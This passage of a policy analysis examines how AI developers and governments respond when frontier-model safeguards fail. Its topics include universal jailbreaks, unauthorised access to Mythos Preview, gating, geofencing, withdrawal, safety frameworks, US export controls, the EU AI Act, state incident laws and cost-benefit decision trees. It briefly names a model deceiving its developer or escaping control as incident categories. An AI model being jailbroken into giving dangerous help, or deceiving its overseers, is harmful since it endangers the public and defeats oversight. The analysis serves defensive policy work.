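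Gating fails if an unapproved person gets hold of an approved account or finds another way in, so checking customers carefully is not enough if contractors can reach the same model. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group had gained access to Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from another company. The group had reportedly used the model since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

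The programmes now include protection against stolen credentials. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to use company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from IP addresses it has approved.

Vetting also excludes people who would use the model responsibly. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's offensive tier, however skilled they are. OpenAI once removed individual users from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process, then told them to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission.

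Gating is quick in an emergency only if the programme already exists. The developer can then block a capability for the public the same day while keeping it available to users it has already approved. New applicants have to wait, and Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the intended two weeks. The developer can later return the capability to the public model, as Anthropic did with vulnerability finding in Fable 5.1.

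A developer can also share a model's abilities without letting people prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit, which blocks most jailbreaks. But an attacker might still benefit from a list of flaws in somebody else's code, so the service needs to control whose code people submit.

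### Geofencing and nationality checks

A developer can set up a geofence within hours if it already records where connections come from. How well the geofence works depends on how the developer checks users' locations.

| Check | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The country a connection appears to come from | A virtual private network (VPN) can make it appear to come from elsewhere |
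| Phone number | That the user can receive texts on a number from an allowed country | People can buy or borrow numbers |
| Government photo ID | Who the user is, and their nationality if it is a passport | Foreign residents often hold local driving licences |
| Business registration | Where a company is registered | It gives no information about the nationality of employees |

Anthropic allows only people physically in a supported country to use Claude, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak everywhere. These geographic limits deter casual attackers abroad, but a foreign intelligence service, which US officials were worried about in June, has the money and staff to get around them. The limits also don't stop an attacker in an allowed country, where the jailbreak still works.

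A nationality rule excludes different people than a location rule does. A French engineer living in Boston would pass a US location check but fail a US nationality check, and an American living in Paris would do the opposite. The June order set a nationality rule, and SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that it made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

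To enforce such a rule, a developer would need proof of citizenship from every user. Anthropic's existing identity check wouldn't always provide it, because the company also accepts driving licences. Citizenship is even harder to verify for business accounts, since many employees may send requests through one company credential. The check also reduces users' privacy, because an outside company, Persona, collects and holds their identity documents and selfies for Anthropic. People without a physical document can't pass, because the check rejects digital IDs and photocopies.

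Restoring access in a country is technically easy, but customers there may not come back. After the June order, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. French politicians urged Europeans to support local companies such as Mistral AI, so that Washington could not switch off Europe's infrastructure.

### Withdrawal

A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it in hours, as Anthropic did in June. This stops all attacks through the service, including those that use jailbreaks the developer hasn't discovered, but attackers can still move to another company's model.

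Withdrawing a model also cuts off legitimate users immediately. According to SiliconANGLE, the British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had been using Anthropic's model for vital research when it disappeared overnight. A customer can often switch its software to another model quickly, but a hospital would still have to check that the replacement's answers were good enough.

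Customers have time for those checks when a developer retires a model on a schedule. OpenAI, for example, has told customers that it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its programming interface on February 1, 2027, and advised them to move to a newer model. Customers get no notice of an emergency withdrawal, so those who depend on a model need to have tested an alternative beforehand.

A partial withdrawal does less damage than a full one. If a jailbreak works only when the model runs for hours as an agent, the developer could switch off long agent sessions and leave ordinary chat available. It could also stop serving the public but keep the model running for a few hospitals and infrastructure companies. Either choice requires controls that can separate those uses, and the developer has to be confident that the jailbreak doesn't work in the uses it still allows.

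A developer can also restore a model in stages. When the June order ended, Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own products first and said that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services would follow as soon as possible. The delay affects customers who can use the model only through one of those services.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it from people who have already downloaded it. They can run it on their own computers and remove any classifier, and the developer has no accounts to ban or records to inspect. Deleting the official download page stops some new users, but anyone with a copy can share it. Companies that host the model can take it offline, which hinders attackers whose own hardware can't run it.

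Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before release isn't a reliable alternative. The Frontier Model Forum warns that, with a small dataset and fairly modest effort, an attacker may be able to restore knowledge that a developer has trained a model to forget. A developer can instead offer the model only through its own service at first, while testers look for jailbreaks, and decide afterwards whether to release the weights. During that period, it can still reverse its decision to offer the model.

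Patches can help people who run open models responsibly. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tested a small trained add-on for two open models, Gemma-9B and Mistral-7B. Three known attacks succeeded every time on the original models, even with a written safety instruction, but never with the add-on. The tests don't show whether the add-on would stop new attacks.

Such a patch can also worsen a model's answers to harmless requests. *PatchBench* (2026) collects prompts that have already produced clearly harmful answers, so researchers can check whether a change inside the model stops those answers without worsening its responses to similar prompts. A bank that runs an open model for customer service might install a good patch the day it comes out, but an attacker with a copy of the same model has no reason to.

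## What safety frameworks and laws require when a safeguard fails

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak that gets a released model to help with biological weapons, and nobody has misused it yet. The developer's own written promises mostly determine whether it has to restrict the model, or even tell a government.

Those promises are in its published safety framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions for halting deployment, but these mainly concern models that become dangerous before their safeguards are ready. The frameworks are much vaguer about safeguards that seem adequate at release but fail later.

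### Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, a week after Fable 5 returned. It does not require Anthropic to restrict a released model whose safeguards fail. Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

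The policy comes closest to a standard for jailbreaks in its section on chemical and biological weapons. The standard applies to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that its safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". So uplift determines which models need the safeguards, and reproducibility is part of how the safeguards are judged. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either and doesn't mention breadth. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

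Our researcher's jailbreak would probably put Anthropic below the standard until the company had a fix, but the policy doesn't specify what should happen in the meantime. The company's next risk report would have to discuss how well the safeguards were working. These reports come out every three to six months, and a jailbreak doesn't oblige the company to publish one sooner.

The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not help with cyberattacks, so the Amazon finding fell under none of them. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with California law.

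Anthropic used to promise more. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if a model needed stronger safeguards than it could provide at once. It could start with stopgaps such as blocking some answers, but if those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases. He writes that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe, but also decides what counts as a good argument.

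The two executives also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic made much the same argument about the Amazon jailbreak. But the rule applies to its periodic risk reports, so the company can answer an individual jailbreak report with that argument without asking either body.

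In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for responding to new jailbreaks. Staff would retrain the classifiers to block the jailbreak, and could strengthen the model's standing instructions if the retrained classifiers weren't ready immediately. Human reviewers would handle difficult cases. The plan doesn't mention withdrawing the model.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has a firmer rule for cases where the remaining risk is too high: "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". This reads like a condition for release, but OpenAI also monitors released models to see whether they need more safeguards.

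OpenAI has to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. It could list a universal jailbreak as one of those conditions, which would come close to setting a trigger, but the framework itself doesn't list one. The framework refers to an incident response plan for rating the severity of safety incidents but doesn't give the severity levels. Under OpenAI's other policy, the Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

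OpenAI and Anthropic use fixed baselines for some biological risks. OpenAI measures help for novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023 in its threshold for novel weapons. A developer therefore couldn't bring a model below either threshold by showing that a competitor's current model gives the same answers. That evidence could count for cyber risks, because OpenAI's lowest cyber tier includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources". So a biological jailbreak and a cyber jailbreak might be treated differently even if they add equally little to today's tools.

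Google DeepMind also bases its threshold on uplift. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, covers models that give attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, the company must internally approve a safety case, the argument that the safeguards are good enough. Google can revise the safety case if it finds problems while monitoring the model after release. The framework doesn't define which kinds of jailbreak would make the safety case inadequate.

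xAI (now SpaceXAI) develops Grok, which was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests. Yet xAI's 2025 framework was the only one of the four with a number that resembles a measure of reproducibility. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests to be released. But METR quotes xAI as saying that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures, which is not a firm commitment.

Whether a model meets the limit also depends on how the developer measures the rate. In FAR.AI's July tests, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of 180 plain technical requests at least once in ten tries. That is about 8% of requests, which is over the limit, but it could be as low as 0.8% of attempts. Under any of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, the rate within the affected domain would be at least 75%. A numerical limit is of little use unless the developer also specifies the number of tries and the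 jailbreaks to include.

### The executive order and the voluntary framework

The US government has no published procedure for a released model whose safeguards fail. On June 2, ten days before the Fable 5 letter, an executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

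The government then forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Government testers with early access might find our researcher's jailbreak before release. It is less clear what the framework would require if she found it after release, as Amazon's researchers found theirs. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials consider a jailbreak's breadth or uplift, or what result would make them object to a release.

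In June, Anthropic promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks. That promise is the closest thing the United States has to a duty to report jailbreaks that haven't harmed anyone, but it applies only to Anthropic.

### The export-control letter

On June 12, the government used a power written for goods and technology leaving the country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as physical goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

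Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but until the June order it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Earlier letters concerned particular customers who might be involved in weapons programmes, whereas this one covered every foreign national.

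It is uncertain whether the regulations reach that far. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been controlling:

- The model's weights fit the rules best, because they are a piece of technology that someone could send abroad. But when people use Fable 5 over the internet, the weights stay on the company's servers. Controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed for the repair.
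- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

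To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would therefore have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. A universal jailbreak that works nearly every time would presumably be good evidence for that argument, while a narrow one that takes several manual steps would be much weaker evidence. But officials didn't have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate before sending the letter.

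An export control is also poorly suited to the danger, because it isn't aimed at American criminals. A developer that could check its users' nationality might comply fully and still let every US citizen use the jailbreak.

The dispute ended without settling these questions, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. Just Security suggests that Commerce publish guidance on the threat it was addressing and what a developer must do to remove that threat. Otherwise, companies may have to keep learning the government's standards from private letters.

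### The EU's power to restrict or recall a model

The EU's AI Act has a written procedure for the same decision. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. An amendment this summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

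The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger to the EU, the Commission can require more safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

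Before requiring any of this, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. The June dispute also ended with commitments, but Anthropic had to negotiate them while its models were offline. The Act doesn't say how broad or reliable a jailbreak must be to raise serious concern, so the Commission has nearly as much discretion as US officials in judging severity. But it must follow a procedure, and the developer can challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

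The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, major damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Our researcher's jailbreak doesn't qualify, because nobody has used it.

The jailbreak could still matter under the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, safeguards should withstand jailbreaking well enough to keep the risk acceptable. A developer must update its report to the Commission's AI Office if it has good reason to think its safety case no longer holds, and a near miss can be a good reason. If the risk has become unacceptable, the developer must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

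The developer makes this assessment first, and may conclude that nothing has changed if it considers the jailbreak minor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although it still has to comply with the Act.

### What California and New York count as an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it, according to the text of the law reproduced by METR. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law doesn't give the state the power to withdraw a model.

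A promise in that framework is therefore enforceable, which gives a developer a reason to word it cautiously. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. If the company broke a promise that appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, it could face criticism but probably not a penalty under this part of the law.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, a requirement that KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described before the bill became law. The law recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm:

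- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.

The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak doesn't fit this category because a person is manipulating the model, so our researcher's finding isn't reportable under any of the four.

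Even a jailbreak that causes a lot of damage might not be a reportable incident. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If criminals used a jailbreak for 10,000 separate break-ins that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but each break-in would be far below the threshold. The definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision, so an attacker who directed each step could cause a billion-dollar loss without creating a reportable incident.

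New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's first version, from June 2025, would have covered critical failures of a developer's controls and unauthorised use of a model if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. A universal biological jailbreak might well have met that test. The final version largely follows California's definitions, so it probably does not cover such a jailbreak.

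| Rules | Is a jailbreak without harm reportable as an incident? | Deadline for a reportable incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No, but the developer may have to update its report on the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably not | 72 hours |

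Requiring a report for every jailbreak would be a mistake. FAR.AI's expert alone assembled 385 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, many of which probably exploited the same few weaknesses, and a state office could do little with 385 reports. But under the current rules, a state may not learn of even the worst jailbreak until people are hurt, when it is too late to ask for a repair. The first version of New York's law was a reasonable compromise, because it required a report when there was evidence of danger, even if no one had been hurt.

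### Proposals for a federal threshold

Congress could replace this mixture of private letters and state laws with one power to block a model. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government stop deployments that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. According to Anthropic's text, the power would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for such a power, along with protection against arbitrary decisions, days before the government switched off his company's models.

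Anthropic later circulated a much narrower draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a model could be blocked only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent and involves more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

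The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the June proposals (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). But "imminent" is a much stricter test than "significant".

The Amazon jailbreak would almost certainly have failed this test, because weaker models could do the same tasks and nobody showed that an attack was about to happen. Our researcher's jailbreak is a harder case. The possible harm is large enough, but a court might not call the danger imminent if nobody is known to be using the technique and making a weapon would take months of laboratory work. The government would then have to wait for signs that someone was building a weapon, and it might never see any.

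The reported threshold also specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. A 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, which has an expected cost of $100 million, could meet the size condition, while a near-certain loss of $900 million could not, although its expected cost is almost nine times as high. A court would have to decide how likely the larger disaster must be, and would need the same evidence on reproducibility, breadth and uplift that a severity grade requires.

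Critics object mainly to the court procedure and the evaluators. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

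The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but they would need no licence, and the developer could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. Two House members from different parties introduced another bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would set standards for evaluators, and Hashim considers it stronger overall than Anthropic's draft, though he thinks the draft has better rules on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

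The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

The events of June help explain part of the draft. Hashim himself describes it as the work of a company that a capricious government had targeted. If Commerce had needed a court order then, it would have had to state what the jailbreak could do and let Anthropic answer, which would have produced better evidence than either side has published. But a contested hearing takes more than a day, and an attacker can use a jailbreak the day it becomes public. A short emergency suspension, followed by a hearing at which the government had to justify it, would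 meet both the need for evidence and the need for speed, but the published accounts of the draft don't describe one.

The same disagreement has held up a bill in the Senate. In September, Semafor reported that the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on legislation, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If the bill covers only those, it won't apply to a cyber jailbreak like Amazon's. The senators were close to an agreement when disputes with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by the news service Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted to require developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving Commerce ongoing power to seek orders against models.

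In November, Amodei (2026) outlined another approach to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Besides risk assessments and audits, he wants limits on how fast companies develop more powerful models, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators with this access might see a jailbreak report and the developer's grade for it long before the danger was imminent enough for a court to act.

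Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work can keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is voluntary, so the company can choose to end it.

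## Deciding which grade justifies which restriction

Anthropic's draft scale doesn't attach a restriction to any grade. Anthropic says it will use the scale to calibrate its responses, but it gives details for only one case, which will be more extreme than nearly every real report. If, for example, attackers are using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, the company will start deploying preliminary mitigations once it has confirmed the severity.

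A developer could decide the other cases in three ways. It could write a table that assigns a restriction to each grade, such as repair for CJS-2 and gating for CJS-3. It could use a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that also covers facts the grade leaves out, such as whether attackers are already using the technique. Or senior staff could judge each case separately. Security teams have faced the same choice with software flaws for about two decades.

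### Why severity scores were a poor guide

A fixed table is quick to use and predictable, and a company can't easily manipulate it in its own favor. Card-payment rules, for example, have required merchants' systems to be free of flaws with a CVSS score of 4.0 or higher. According to Resilient Cyber, US agencies also relied mainly on CVSS scores to set their repair deadlines.

Many flaws score high, but attackers exploit few of them. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that fixing every flaw with a score of 7.0 or more would mean acting on over half of all published flaws. The company helps build an alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model updates the estimate daily from evidence such as published attack code and online mentions of the flaw. EPSS doesn't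 measure how much damage an attack would do.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared the third version of EPSS with CVSS. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 9.1 would have covered 33.5% of the flaws that attackers exploited. A team that used EPSS would have covered 90.4% with roughly the same amount of work.

Newer evidence is more mixed. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) used each system to select 5% of recently published flaws, then counted how many of those later joined the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 joined the list, and the EPSS selection included 16 of them while the CVSS selection included 5. For the first quarter of 2026, the CVSS selection included 4 of 11 and the EPSS selection 3, but that sample is too small to show which system is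 better.

On the 2025 list, so many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8 that the tie-breaker, publication date, decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places. A table based on CJS would have a similar problem because CJS has only five levels.

Neither system gives reliable warning. In the 2025 test, 21 of the 40 exploited flaws were on neither list. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws it examined from the government's list had reached an EPSS probability of 50% before the government added them.

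An EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build, because it would need records of which jailbreaks criminals have used. But a developer that hosts its own model can search its logs for misuse involving a particular jailbreak technique, which most software makers can't do.

### Decision trees and the 2026 directive

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a decision tree. CERT/CC lists its design goals, which include producing decisions as outputs and making the reasons for them transparent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from the AI testers at CAISI, has its own version. As Koscinski and colleagues describe it, the tree has four questions:

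- Are attackers exploiting the flaw, is there only a public demonstration, or is there neither?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the affected software?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- Would the effect on essential services and public well-being be low, medium or high?

Each of the 36 possible combinations of answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner. "Act" means involving leadership and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

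On June 10, 2026, two days before the Fable 5 order, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which uses a similar approach. For each security flaw, federal agencies must now ask whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total control of the system. If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait for the next major system upgrade.

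CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of flaws had the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade. Staff could therefore concentrate on a few urgent repairs. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. There are no results yet, because agencies have until December 7 to meet the timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the government's security programme for cloud services, makes matching rules mandatory on the same day.

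A decision tree can still give poor results if its thresholds are wrong. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that when Koscinski and colleagues applied SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws, it put too many of them in its high-priority categories, as CVSS did.

### A decision tree for jailbreaks

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a permanent US government process for grading jailbreaks and matching the response to the risk. The process would assess breadth, danger and availability, as well as depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task by an agent. CJS has no axis for depth. The possible responses range from repair to cutting off public access, but CNAS doesn't specify which findings justify which response.

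A developer could start with a tree like this one:

| Does it add materially to public tools? | Breadth | Can attackers easily get it? | Default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Routine repair, if it is worth the false alarms |
| Yes | Narrow | No | Repair before anyone publishes it |
| Yes | Narrow | Yes | Tighter filter until the repair is ready |
| Yes | Universal | No | Tighter filter; prepare to gate the capability |
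| Yes | Universal | Yes | Gate the capability, or withdraw the model if gating isn't possible |

A narrow jailbreak that supplies the one missing step for a biological weapon belongs in the universal rows, because its narrowness hardly limits the harm. If graders don't know whether attackers can get a technique, they should judge by how obvious the technique is.

Case-by-case judgement can consider facts that no decision tree covers, such as a hospital's dependence on the model. But the government and Anthropic decided the June case that way, and outsiders still can't check whether the decision was right. A reasonable compromise is to use the tree for the default and let senior staff depart from it if they record why. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt SSVC but advises them not to change the questions and their definitions. If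 developers kept the same questions and definitions for jailbreaks, they could choose different responses and still compare their findings.

### Weighing harm against cost

The responses in such a tree should follow from a comparison of harm and cost. A restriction is worth its cost if

*H* × *s* > *C*

where *H* is the expected harm per day from attackers who use the jailbreak, *s* is the share of that harm the restriction would prevent, and *C* is its daily cost to users. That cost includes the work of defenders who lose access to the model. If an attacker would switch to another tool and do the same damage, the restriction hasn't prevented that damage. If *H* already excludes harm that other tools would allow, *s* shouldn't exclude it again.

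If several restrictions pass the test, the developer should choose the one whose benefit in prevented harm most exceeds its drawbacks, which may not be the strictest.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a tighter filter costs users $20,000 a day and prevents half the harm. Gating the model's cyber abilities costs $300,000 and prevents 90%. Withdrawal costs $15 million and prevents all of it, because attackers have no equally good alternative. The developer has to respond to one of three jailbreaks:

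- A narrow public jailbreak, which 100 people a day try. One in a hundred succeeds and does $50,000 of damage, so the expected harm is $50,000 a day.
- A universal secret jailbreak. There is a 0.1% chance each day that a capable group gets hold of it and does $500 million of damage, so the expected harm is $500,000 a day.
- A universal public jailbreak, which 2,000 people a day try. One in fifty succeeds and does $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $40 million a day.

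The table shows the harm each restriction prevents per day minus its cost.

| Jailbreak | Tighter filter | Gating | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, public | +$5,000 | −$255,000 | −$14.95 million |
| Universal, secret | +$230,000 | +$150,000 | −$14.5 million |
| Universal, public | +$19.98 million | +$35.7 million | +$25 million |

The filter is the best response to the first two jailbreaks. Gating also passes the test for the secret jailbreak, but it costs $280,000 more than the filter and prevents only $200,000 more harm. Gating is best for the universal public jailbreak. Without a vetting programme, the developer's best remaining choice is withdrawal, so having a programme ready is worth $10.7 million a day in this example.

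### How alternatives, repairs and doubt change the answer

If another available model is almost as useful to attackers, so that 90% of the harm would happen anyway, each restriction prevents only a tenth as much harm as before. Withdrawal would then prevent $4 million of harm from the universal public jailbreak but cost $15 million, so it fails the test. Gating still passes. For the narrow jailbreak, even the filter fails, because it would cost $20,000 and prevent $2,500 of harm.

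A government that can restrict both models should consider them together. If withdrawing the second model also costs $15 million, and attackers have no third option, withdrawing both would cost $30 million and prevent $40 million in harm. Each developer could correctly conclude that withdrawing its own model isn't worthwhile, even though withdrawing both would be better than doing nothing. Withdrawing both doesn't help if the second model is open-weight and attackers have already downloaded it.

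A quick repair makes a drastic restriction harder to justify, because switching a model off and on again has one-off costs. Without gating, withdrawal beats the filter by about $5 million a day for the universal public jailbreak. If customers also spend $30 million moving to another model and back, withdrawal has to last about six days to make up for that cost. A developer that can finish a repair within a day, as Sangfor usually does, should keep the filter on while it works on the repair. Speed also helps with the secret jailbreak, because the chance that a capable group gets hold of it is about 0.2% over two days but 6% over 60.

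Uncertainty can justify a stricter response than the most likely grade would. Suppose the graders are 95% sure that a jailbreak is only as harmful as the narrow public one in the example, but see a 5% chance that it is as harmful as the universal public one. The expected harm is then 0.95 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $40 million, or about $2 million a day, and gating becomes the best response. If a test rules out the worse possibility the next day, the developer can go back to the filter.

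The estimate of harm could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and people will disagree about how to value a death in dollars. The calculation is still useful because it can show which estimate the decision depends on. In the last example, gating is better than the filter if the chance of the worse case is above about 1.6%, so the graders don't have to agree on whether it is 5% or 20%.

### The case for proportion

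Anthropic argued in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if everyone did it. This is true if every model has narrow jailbreaks and the same standard applies to all of them.

There is good evidence that every model can be jailbroken. Davies's team jailbroke every frontier model it tried, and Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, so it is no reason to stop trying to make jailbreaks harder to find.

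It is less clear that the same standard would have applied to everyone. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic's objection still has force even if officials thought Mythos was uniquely dangerous and meant the standard only for the most capable model, because every release that advances the state of the art is the most capable model for a while. A better rule would restrict a model only if there is a substantial chance that the jailbreak gives attackers one of the model's new abilities.

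Supporters of proportionate restrictions also point to people who use these models for defence. Anthropic argues that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders, who learn what to repair, more than it helps attackers. That depends on defenders repairing the flaws in time. According to a Verizon report cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median full fix took 43 days. An attacker with a jailbroken model might therefore have weeks to exploit the flaws it finds.

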